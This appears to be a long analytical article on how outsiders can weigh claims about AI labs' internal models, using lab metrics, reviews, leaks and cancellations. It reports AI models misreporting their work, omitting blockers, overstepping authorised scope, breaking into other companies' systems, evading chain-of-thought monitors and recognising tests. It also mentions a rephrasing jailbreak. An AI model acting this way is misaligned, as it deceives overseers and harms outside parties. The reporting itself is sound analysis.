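The paper proposes that assessors start with three subjects: how a lab monitors its internal agents, how it restricts them, and whether its models are aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. The list does not include the models' capabilities, so an assessor might spend months inside a lab that had made a startling advance and publish a thorough report that neither confirmed nor denied it.

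External auditors will usually help even less with a capability claim. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. California's SB 53, which inspired the Illinois law, lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence and allows government bodies to verify it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, takes its title from this approach. A compliance audit can show that a lab ran the tests it promised without making the model's scores public.

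### The lab's own numbers

Labs also publish figures about themselves, which deserve more weight than a spokesperson's answer to a journalist because they are specific enough to embarrass the lab if they are wrong. Their usual weakness is the company's choice of what to measure.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate varied widely by type of work, with the agents succeeding at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Two OpenAI employees on different teams could therefore give a reporter opposite but accurate accounts of how useful the agents are.

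The figures also depend on which tasks are "handed to them", because researchers choose what to delegate and change their habits as they learn what the agents are good at. The real improvement is larger than the figures suggest if researchers now give the agents harder work than in March, and smaller if they have only learned which jobs to keep for themselves.

Two reviews by METR show how a lab's published evidence can mislead without containing an outright falsehood. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and its framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if this had been the only evidence, but accepted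 it because other evidence, including its own tests, supported it.

The second case is more telling because the error understated the advance. Anthropic's public risk report for August acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called an overall speed-up above two "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was accurate for that number, but "about two" would have been more informative.

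One threshold in Anthropic's RSP applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and can plausibly attribute this to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from the public documents alone that Anthropic had also passed the RSP threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met that threshold, citing what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress. This is about as strong as a lab's statement about itself can be, because companies can face legal action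 over false statements in such filings.

### Why the multipliers disagree

By late 2026 there were several very different figures for how much AI speeds up AI research, and they can all be right because they measure different things. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled. Cotra cites informal reports in which Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work.

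Cotra shows how doubling the rate of progress could require researchers to work ten times as fast. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose each contributed half of the old rate of progress. If compute keeps growing as before, the methods have to improve three times as fast for the total rate to double (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

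Better methods need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple model that Cotra uses, research output rises with the square root of each. Without extra computing power, doubling the output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the present requirement to perhaps ten times the labour.

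Cotra calls the result very uncertain, and its closeness to the staff's own figure of twelve shouldn't count for much. Several of the assumptions could change the answer by a factor of two, and METR has found that people in such surveys struggle to judge their own speed-up accurately. The calculation still helps someone reading a leak, because it shows that "Our researchers are ten times faster" and METR's figure of two may describe the same company in the same month, even though the first sounds wildly exaggerated beside the second. OpenAI's 3.1 isn't comparable to either figure, because it measures how long the agents worked, whether or not the work was useful.

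### Demonstrations, remarks and forecasts

A demonstration to a journalist shows that a model can do something at least once. The company normally picks the task and the time, and the journalist can't come back next week to try again. A demonstration is much better evidence if the journalist brings an unseen problem, asks how many attempts the model has had, and takes the output to an expert to check. These steps bring it closer to the first kind of evidence in the table.

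Executives' remarks usually come without evidence that readers can check. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that he also called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. A senior scientist who asks his own industry to slow down deserves more attention than one who boasts about the next product. But his statement, though good evidence of what he believes, is poor evidence of what any particular model can do.

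The forecasting record of the past two years doesn't support discounting such remarks heavily, as many readers do because they assume that people in the industry always exaggerate. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself was more bullish than most, but he predicted that models would score only 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94 per cent by September.

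Other careful observers made the same mistake. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the best model's time horizon on software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, that already looked much too conservative. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. After Mythos appeared, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether progress had sped up.

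In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives reasons for scepticism about the forecast. The Riemann proof is the kind of result the forecast implied for mathematics, but "most disciplines" is a much higher standard, and the forecast period has not ended.

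Todd's results suggest treating an executive's predicted date as somewhat early, without dismissing the prediction. But they come from a single period of very fast progress, and the same optimism could look foolish in a slower one. They are also less useful for judging claims about models that already exist, because an executive describing what an internal model did last week either knows or doesn't, while one predicting next year's models is guessing, with better information than most people have. Companies can also understate their progress in public, as Anthropic's August report shows.

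## How to check whether staff were alarmed and whether the danger was real

Stories about frightened staff usually mix up three questions: whether anyone at the lab raised a concern, how many colleagues shared it, and whether they were right. One engineer's email can be enough to answer the first. Answering the second requires a count, or at least some idea of who agreed and how close they were to the work. Answering the third requires evidence about the model rather than about how people felt.

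| Evidence | Did staff raise a concern? | How widely was it shared? | Were they right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named statement | Yes, for that person | Only if many people sign it | Little help without results |
| An internal document | Yes, with a date and exact wording | Shows who received it, not who agreed | Only if it contains results |
| A test result | No | No | Yes, for the behaviour tested |
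| A changed decision | Usually | Shows that people with power accepted it | Shows that the model missed a standard, not by how much |
| A later incident | No | No | Yes, if the concern was about that kind of event |

News stories are weakest on the middle question. Axios's November report, for example, referred to "many employees" without giving a number. Open letters signed by staff are better evidence, although the signers are not a random sample.

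### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best-confirmed case so far, because a named official explained it on the day the story broke. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal on the evening of 28 September 2026, reported that the company had dropped the model over concerns its researchers raised during internal testing. OpenAI had planned to release it in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two areas.

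One was honesty. The model didn't always tell users the truth about what it had and hadn't done. The other was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model would continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Each fault makes the other worse, since a user given a false account of the work may never learn that the model overstepped.

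Both may have been side effects of an improvement. Beaumont wrote that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and Jain said it had improved on "model laziness". A model that gives up less easily will have more chances to push past a limit.

Zeff used the word "deception", and so did Ray in summarising Jain's statement. But the word doesn't appear in the long quotation from Jain in Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, which describes the problem as "how it communicates back to the user". A model that reports running a check it never ran fits either description. But "deception" may lead readers to imagine a model with a secret plan, and nothing OpenAI said about GPT-6.1 Astra goes that far. The safest claim is that the model misreported its work more than GPT-6 Astra did.

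Within little more than four hours of Zeff's story, Ray, Beaumont and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) had also reported OpenAI's decision. Zeff wrote that OpenAI was "scrapping" the release, while Beaumont wrote that it was "delaying" it. Both words are defensible, because GPT-6.1 Astra never came out, but OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026).

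Not all of this coverage is separate confirmation. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) republishes Beaumont's AP story, and Moon's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026) relies on the New York Times. The public's information about the tests comes from OpenAI, mostly from Jain. OpenAI's word is enough to confirm the cancellation, since a company knows whether it has cancelled a release, but it is only one well-placed source for the test results.

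It is also unclear how alarmed anyone was. Jain's verdict that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" does not suggest panic, and Beaumont mentions researchers' concerns without saying how many researchers had them. A single bad evaluation can stop a release however many people are worried. So even the best-confirmed case gives a firm answer to the first question but almost none to the second.

### The missing scores

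OpenAI named the areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra did badly but seems never to have published the scores. It did publish results for the models before and after it, which give a rough idea of what "worse" could mean.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, rated that model better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If Sol had received 100 flags and GPT-6 Astra 50, Jain's statement would be consistent with GPT-6.1 Astra receiving either 60 or 150. With 60, it would be worse than its predecessor but still clearly better than Sol. With 150, it would be the worst of the three.

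A model "worse than GPT-6 Astra" might have been worse than something already troubling. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published results of simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson reports that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI and AISI ran different tests, so both sets of results can be correct.

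Readers looking for Astra's scores could also pick up the wrong document. On 26 October OpenAI published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes a test of deceptive interactions with users. The addendum covers a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, so its results can't be used in place of Astra's.

### What OpenAI released instead

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. According to OpenAI's summary of its safety tests, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on this behavior, which the company apparently calls "blocker deception".

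This looks a lot like one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may have been much milder in the new model. OpenAI may have decided that stronger safeguards made up for it, or may have become less willing to wait. Outsiders would need the cancelled model's score to choose between these explanations.

Another difficulty with the published results is that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI also found that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Mowshowitz argues that similar scores for the two models mean OpenAI is losing ground, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. That seems a good reason to trust good scores less. Bad scores are more reliable,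 since a model has little reason to fake misbehaviour.

One concern about GPT-6.2 Astra is much better documented. SecureBio, a group that tests models for biological risks, gained access on 26 October and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with some outer protections switched off, rarely refused requests in one of the group's tests. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them all. Variants with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so customers would probably not have met the problem. The public record shows who raised the concern, when, on what evidence, and what the company changed, while for GPT-6.1 Astra it covers only the beginning and end of that sequence.

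### Why a cancellation counts for more than a quotation

Cancelling a finished model is stronger evidence of alarm than a worried quotation, because cancelling is expensive and a company with thousands of employees will nearly always have somebody willing to supply a quotation. OpenAI cancelled one the day before its annual developer conference, and Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. He expects critics to call the decision a publicity stunt, but points to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

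The cancellation of a finished model can be much stronger evidence that safety staff are seriously concerned than a worried quotation in the press. Suppose a worried quotation reaches the press 90 per cent of the time when safety staff are seriously concerned and 50 per cent of the time when they have only everyday complaints. The quotation then has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 (90 divided by 50). Suppose also that a lab cancels a finished model 20 per cent of the time when its safety staff are seriously concerned and 1 per cent of the time when they aren't, which gives a ratio of 20. If a reader starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance of serious concern, the quotation alone raises it to about 31 per cent, and the cancellation alone raises it to about 83 per cent.

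These numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on the 1 per cent. Labs also drop models that cost too much to run or disappoint the people who try them, and if they did so often, a cancellation without a stated reason would be much weaker evidence. Jain's explanation on the record ties this cancellation to safety. The decision also needed the agreement of people who could see the test results and who answer for the company's revenue, including the committees that can stop a release, whereas an anonymous quotation may reflect the view of only the person who gave it.

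All of this is evidence of concern, but it doesn't show how large the danger was. A release decision has only a few possible outcomes, so a model that narrowly misses a standard can be treated the same as one that misses it by a wide margin. The standard may also have as much to do with quality as with safety. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work, even if the worst result is an unfinished spreadsheet.

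Companies also set different standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training in August, only days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were solid enough for it to carry on. A reader can't tell from these two decisions alone whether OpenAI had the more dangerous models or was more cautious that month because it had just had a serious incident.

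GPT-6 Astra's history shows why a company's decision to release or cancel a model is a poor measure of the model's danger. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI expanded its safety testing of the model and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security rules. OpenAI feared that the model had critical hacking abilities. That fear proved correct, but OpenAI still released the model on 3 September. It never released the model's successor, which it faulted for overstepping and misreporting.

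Cancelling a release also leaves the model inside the company. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe there too, but that it sets an "extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. If the main worry is that the model will act without permission during tests or internal work, keeping it from customers doesn't remove the risk.

### LaMDA and a sincere mistake

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, made it about as clear as anyone could that he was alarmed. He had been testing the chatbot LaMDA for hateful and discriminatory language, and he came to believe that it was sentient, meaning able to have feelings and experiences. He took the claim to his managers, then to the Washington Post under his own name, and he published a long transcript of conversations with the model. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and fired him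 that July.

Few people agreed with him. Google's reviewers looked into the claim and rejected it, and the company later called it "wholly unfounded". Google had an interest in rejecting the claim, but most outside researchers also rejected it, including former Google ethicists who had fallen out with the company.

The transcript was the main evidence, and it was weaker than it looked. LaMDA had learned from human writing, in which people often describe their feelings, so it would probably have produced moving sentences about its inner life whether or not it had one. That puts the likelihood ratio of those sentences close to 1. Lemoine and a collaborator had also joined several sessions into one conversation, and an early question assumed that LaMDA wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. Because that question was leading, the answers are poor evidence of what LaMDA would otherwise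 have said.

Lemoine lost his job over the claim, which is strong evidence that he meant it but adds nothing to the transcript as evidence about LaMDA. OpenAI also gave something up when it made its decision, but it had first run tests that other people could in principle repeat, comparing the model's account of its work with a log of what it actually did. No comparable test exists for sentience, so Lemoine's critics couldn't strictly prove him wrong, but they could show that he had given them no good reason to believe the claim.

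Google's rejection alone should not have settled the matter. Companies sometimes dismiss warnings that turn out to be correct, and staff can miss a danger that is already present.

### What the Hugging Face incident confirmed

If a reporter had asked in June 2026 whether OpenAI's staff were alarmed by their agents' behaviour, the on-call team that let the test continue would truthfully have said "not very". That answer would have understated the risk, because agents under test got into the systems of Hugging Face and other companies.

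An incident like the one at Hugging Face gives outsiders some evidence that doesn't come from the lab. A company whose systems were broken into has its own records and its own reasons to speak, so the public doesn't have to rely on an anonymous employee or on the lab's choice of tests. Safety researchers had worried for years that a capable agent, given a hard enough task, might ignore the limits its developers had set, and the incident made that worry hard to dismiss as hypothetical.

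OpenAI's reaction supports the same conclusion. In August, it named the incident as one of two developments that had underscored the growing risks of more capable systems. It also tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek. Fast Company Middle East describes a new evaluation, drawing on the incident, that checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its intended scope. Such a test can show how often a model oversteps, which a single incident can't. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was less likely to go rogue overall than earlier models. Within a month, it was cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model went beyond what users had authorised.

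Beaumont reported that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models the week before the cancellation, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. Jackson adds that the company apparently took weeks to tell officials that its agents had accessed Australian government medical data. Each new case makes it less plausible that the Hugging Face incident was isolated.

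The more specifically a warning predicted an incident, the more credit it deserves. An employee who wrote in May that "something will go wrong" deserves little, because something usually does. One who wrote that agents under test might get into other companies' systems deserves more, because that prediction could easily have failed. Dated documents are especially valuable because people tend to remember their doubts as sharper than they were. The break-in made stories about models escaping from tests more believable, but it had no bearing on whether an unreleased model had made a scientific breakthrough or learned to hide its reasoning.

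It also doesn't show how often such incidents happen. Agents at OpenAI must have completed a great many tests that summer without reaching anyone else's systems, and a reader who doesn't know how many can't calculate a rate from the handful of known incidents.

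## How to allow for motives and for what goes unreported

Outsiders hear only about the concerns that somebody chose to announce or leak. Some people think the public hears too much alarm as a result, because talk of frightening models helps AI labs sell products, raise money and obtain rules that suit them. Others think the public hears too little, because employees who speak up risk their pay, shares and careers.

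### Fear as a sales pitch

In the most persuasive version of the marketing reading, a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations have to convince investors and customers that their technology is extraordinarily powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. He applies this argument even to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the fear of extinction was "not a marketing stunt".

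Other critics see the warnings as more calculated. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), reads them as a demand for unprecedented investment that also distracts from the harm AI already does. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues similarly that stories of "rogue" agents win press coverage and impress investors.

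Serazio's version is hard to refute because a sincere warning and a cynical one can produce the same headline. For the same reason, it doesn't help a reader judge whether a particular model is dangerous. If a lab would issue a warning whether or not it was true, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the reader's estimate of how likely it is to be true. A motive is also no reason to conclude that the claim is probably false, though people who spot one often do.

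OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 fits the marketing explanation better than most later cases do. In February the company released a paper, some code and a small version of the text generator with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It withheld the full version, which had 1,558 million parameters, for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and other malicious material. VentureBeat reported that other researchers could not fully verify the results, and that François Chollet, creator of the Keras programming library, was among those who called the decision a fear-mongering publicity stunt. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) explained the theory behind that charge, which was that OpenAI knew "AI is dangerous" would attract more coverage than another research paper and had given journalists access to a model that the public couldn't use.

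In May, according to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI changed its policy to a "staged release" of larger and larger versions. In its six-month review, OpenAI said that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, about half the full size, could still change the plan. It released the full model in November and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" (Sophos, 2019).

The uneventful release suggests that GPT-2 was not very dangerous, but it doesn't show why OpenAI had held it back, since a cautious lab and a lab that wanted headlines could have followed the same timetable. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers at the time saw the delay as deliberate hype, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed an early attempt to set norms for publishing risky work, even if GPT-2 itself wasn't especially risky. OpenAI also had no product on sale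 in early 2019, so the delay cost it almost no revenue. The delay is therefore much weaker evidence of real alarm than the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council on science and technology, accuses the labs of seeking regulatory capture. The term usually means that an industry has gained control of its regulator, but Sacks uses it for rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

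He renewed his criticism at the end of November 2026, after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block training or releases. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his argument that such rules impose fixed costs, which a big lab with a single family of models can absorb but the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. In an invented example, compliance that costs $5 million a year would take 0.01 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, and half the revenue of one that earns $10 million.

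Sacks also made a more concrete complaint about a bill that Anthropic had drafted. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft counted a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Since computing power keeps getting cheaper, a fixed threshold would eventually cover start-ups too. Anyone can check this objection against the text of the bill, and raising the threshold as frontier models use more computing power would address most of it.

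Anthropic's position in the market adds to the suspicion. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that bound everyone could help preserve that lead.

Amodei had already answered the general charge in August, saying that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" (Fortune, 2026). One part of his November plan, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help to develop the next one, does look like such a proposal, because the labs whose models already do much of their research would lose the most from it. The audits fit Sacks's account more easily.

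Sacks has not always been sure of Anthropic's motive. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, reported him saying on a March 2026 podcast that the company might be acting from ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors. If so, the fear is sincere, and the dispute is about whether the rules are any good. Sacks made his career investing in start-ups, so readers should allow for his motives too.

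In September, Trump's former AI czar told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down but should stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). That suggests a fair test of a lab's sincerity is whether it accepts a burden before any law imposes the same burden on its competitors.

### What employees have to lose

Anthropic's share sale on 19 November 2026 showed how much money its employees could lose by speaking out. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, calculated that the company's 5,300 employees held about $232 billion in shares at the offer price of $83, or $44 million each. The average is misleading, because at least 400 early hires had $100 million or more and many recent ones must have had far less, but even a small fraction of $44 million is a lot to risk by talking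 to a reporter.

Most of that wealth was still on paper. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their shares on the first trading day. Insiders could not sell their next batch of shares until 15 December, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). So when the Axios story appeared on 24 November, an employee with average holdings had about $40 million in shares that they could not yet sell, and a 5 per cent fall in the share price would have cut the value of those shares by about $2 million.

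Losing the job could cost more. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that those dismissed could lose lucrative future payouts. According to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions.

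These two cases show that speaking out can harm the person who does it and that some people do it anyway, but they can't show how many decided not to. The Transformer article's writer, a reporter who worked on Edward Snowden's documents, has found that whistleblowers usually come to the press as a last resort, after raising the concern informally more than once and then trying an official channel. But a reporter meets only the people who got that far and can't count those who gave up after the first conversation with a manager.

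Resignations can be a sign of alarm, but if the most worried people leave, the remaining staff will seem calmer on average, even though the models are no safer. Recruitment has the opposite effect, because safety teams attract people who were already worried about AI. Nobody outside the labs knows which effect is larger.

### Leaks, delays and the share price

If the labs planted these stories, they should make the models look powerful and the companies look responsible. The Axios report does make the models look powerful, but several employees also told Mills that their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, which makes the companies look less responsible. The leak about GPT-6.1 Astra is even harder to explain as marketing, since a model that misreports its own work is unlikely to attract customers.

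Costly decisions also count against the idea that the alarm is only talk. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei confirmed in his November essay that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule for frontier models and delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. No law required either delay, so both pass the test that Sacks's September advice implies. Outsiders can't check how much the delays cost, though, because only Anthropic knows whether it would otherwise have been ready on time.

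Warning about the dangers of AI can bring a lab trouble as well as investment. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found that they could get Anthropic's Fable model to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. The finding triggered a government order, and Fortune (2026) reported the view that the resulting fight would hurt Anthropic more than anyone, including in its future valuation. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by October, lawmakers and White House officials saw the industry's leaders as a growing political liability. A lab that invented dangers to win friendly rules would have taken a considerable risk.

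Alexander argues that the corporate-plot theories are "clearly false", and part of his evidence is strong. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when OpenAI and Anthropic didn't exist and he didn't work in the technology industry. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, more than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 10 per cent or higher. It is hard to believe the labs made up a fear that so many outsiders share. But this evidence doesn't weaken Serazio's argument, since a company can profit from a fear its founder has held for years. It also concerns AI in general, so it doesn't help in judging a claim about one model.

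The Axios report came five days after the share sale, and that timing doesn't much support either reading. Talk of powerful secret models would have helped Anthropic most before 19 November, while it was setting the offer price. By the 24th it had the money, and Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, reports that Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, had each sold more than $280 million of stock in the offering.

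The shares fell below the offer price that morning, a few hours after the story appeared, and at one point were down 7 per cent. But technology shares were falling generally, and an analyst whom Dina quotes thought the offering had simply been overpriced, so the drop doesn't prove that the leak hurt the company.

Employees may have waited for the listing before they talked, which would fit the suppression reading. But interviewing more than two dozen people takes time, so Mills probably started well before the listing and simply published when the story was ready.

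Investors had already read worse in the prospectus that Anthropic made public in October, which warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Its risk section ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The State of AI, a trade site, argues that Anthropic risked little by making such warnings until it put them in a document that carries legal liability. That is a good point, but liability also gives lawyers a reason to list every danger they can think of, because investors can more easily sue over a risk that the company left out. The prospectus is therefore better evidence that Anthropic considers a catastrophe possible than that it considers one likely.

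### Who might distort what

"The lab" is too large a unit for judging motives, because the people involved in a story want different things.

| Party | What they may want or fear | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Sales, investment and favourable rules; fear of lawsuits and government orders | Plays up what a model can do and plays down failures of control |
| Executive | Influence, reputation and the value of a large shareholding | Talks about the industry's future dangers more than the company's recent mistakes |
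| Safety employee | Wants others to take the danger seriously, and perhaps a bigger team; fears losing job and shares | Overstates how many colleagues agree, or stays vague or silent |
| Rival faction | Wants a change of leadership or policy | Picks out the true facts that help its side and assumes the worst of its opponents |
| Reporter | Wants an exclusive, readers and continued access to sources | Chooses the more dramatic wording and goes easy on useful sources |

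An account from one faction can be accurate and still mislead. Alexander quotes the New Yorker on a 2017 dispute at OpenAI, in which Page Hedley, a lawyer Amodei had hired, proposed a coalition of labs to prevent an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, kept coming back to how the company could raise more money and win. Hedley may have remembered this correctly, but someone on Brockman's side might have remembered different parts of the same meetings.

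Reporters have personal ties too. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* discloses that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic, so readers can allow for that connection, which they can't do when a source is anonymous.

The table is most useful when somebody says the opposite of what their motives would predict. A company that admits it lost control of a model deserves more belief than one that boasts about its model's intelligence. When a claim fits the motive, the reader needs evidence from another source. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The announcement advertised the models' power, and its timing helped the essay. But experts' reactions are better evidence about the discovery than Anthropic's motives are. VandeHei and Allen report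 that outside cryptographers took it seriously enough to form an emergency review group, although experts noted that the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power.

### What a leak is worth, and what silence is worth

Even if every source is honest, the alarms that become public are not a random sample. Suppose, using invented numbers, that employees raise 200 alarms a year inside the labs and that 10 of them concern serious problems. Half of the serious ones leak, because more people know about them and care enough to take the risk. Of the other 190, 5 per cent leak.

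In an average year the public then hears of 14.5 alarms, of which 5 are serious and 9.5 are not. A leaked alarm has about a 34 per cent chance of being serious (5 ÷ 14.5), nearly seven times the 5 per cent chance for an alarm picked at random inside the labs. It is still more likely to be minor than serious.

The result depends heavily on how often the minor alarms leak. If 15 per cent of them do, the public hears about 28.5 of them along with the same 5 serious ones, and the chance that a leaked alarm is serious falls to 15 per cent. The marketing reading implies that this leak rate is high, while the suppression reading implies that the leak rate for serious alarms is low. Both can be right at once, as in the last row of this table.

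| Serious alarms that leak | Other alarms that leak | Chance that a leaked alarm is serious | Serious alarms that never surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 34% | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 15% | 15% | 5 of 10 |
| 20% | 5% | 17% | 8 of 10 |
| 20% | 15% | 7% | 8 of 10 |

In that last case, the reader learns almost nothing from a leak, because it raises the probability only from 5 to 7 per cent, and most of the serious problems stay hidden. Serious alarms could plausibly leak that rarely if only a few people know about them. But a good newsroom rejects many weak stories, which lowers the rate for minor alarms and makes a published report stronger evidence than a rumour on social media.

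Silence is less reassuring than it seems. Under the first row's assumptions, 185.5 alarms a year stay private and 5 of those are serious, so an alarm that hasn't leaked still has a 2.7 per cent chance of being serious, compared with 5 per cent for all alarms. If a lab has one serious problem in a year, there is an even chance that the press won't report it. If leaks were independent of each other, the chance of all ten serious problems staying hidden would be only 1 in 1,024, so a year with no serious leaks from any lab would be more reassuring. But employees at the same company face the same lawyers, the same restrictions on selling shares and the same small job market, so whatever keeps one of them quiet will probably keep the others quiet too.

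## A worked example, the Q* letter at OpenAI

In the three years since Reuters published the Q* story in November 2023, people close to OpenAI's board have disputed part of it, OpenAI has released what looks like the product of the research, and several of those involved have testified under oath. The story's technical claims have held up well, but its claims about the boardroom have become harder to believe.

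### One night, three versions

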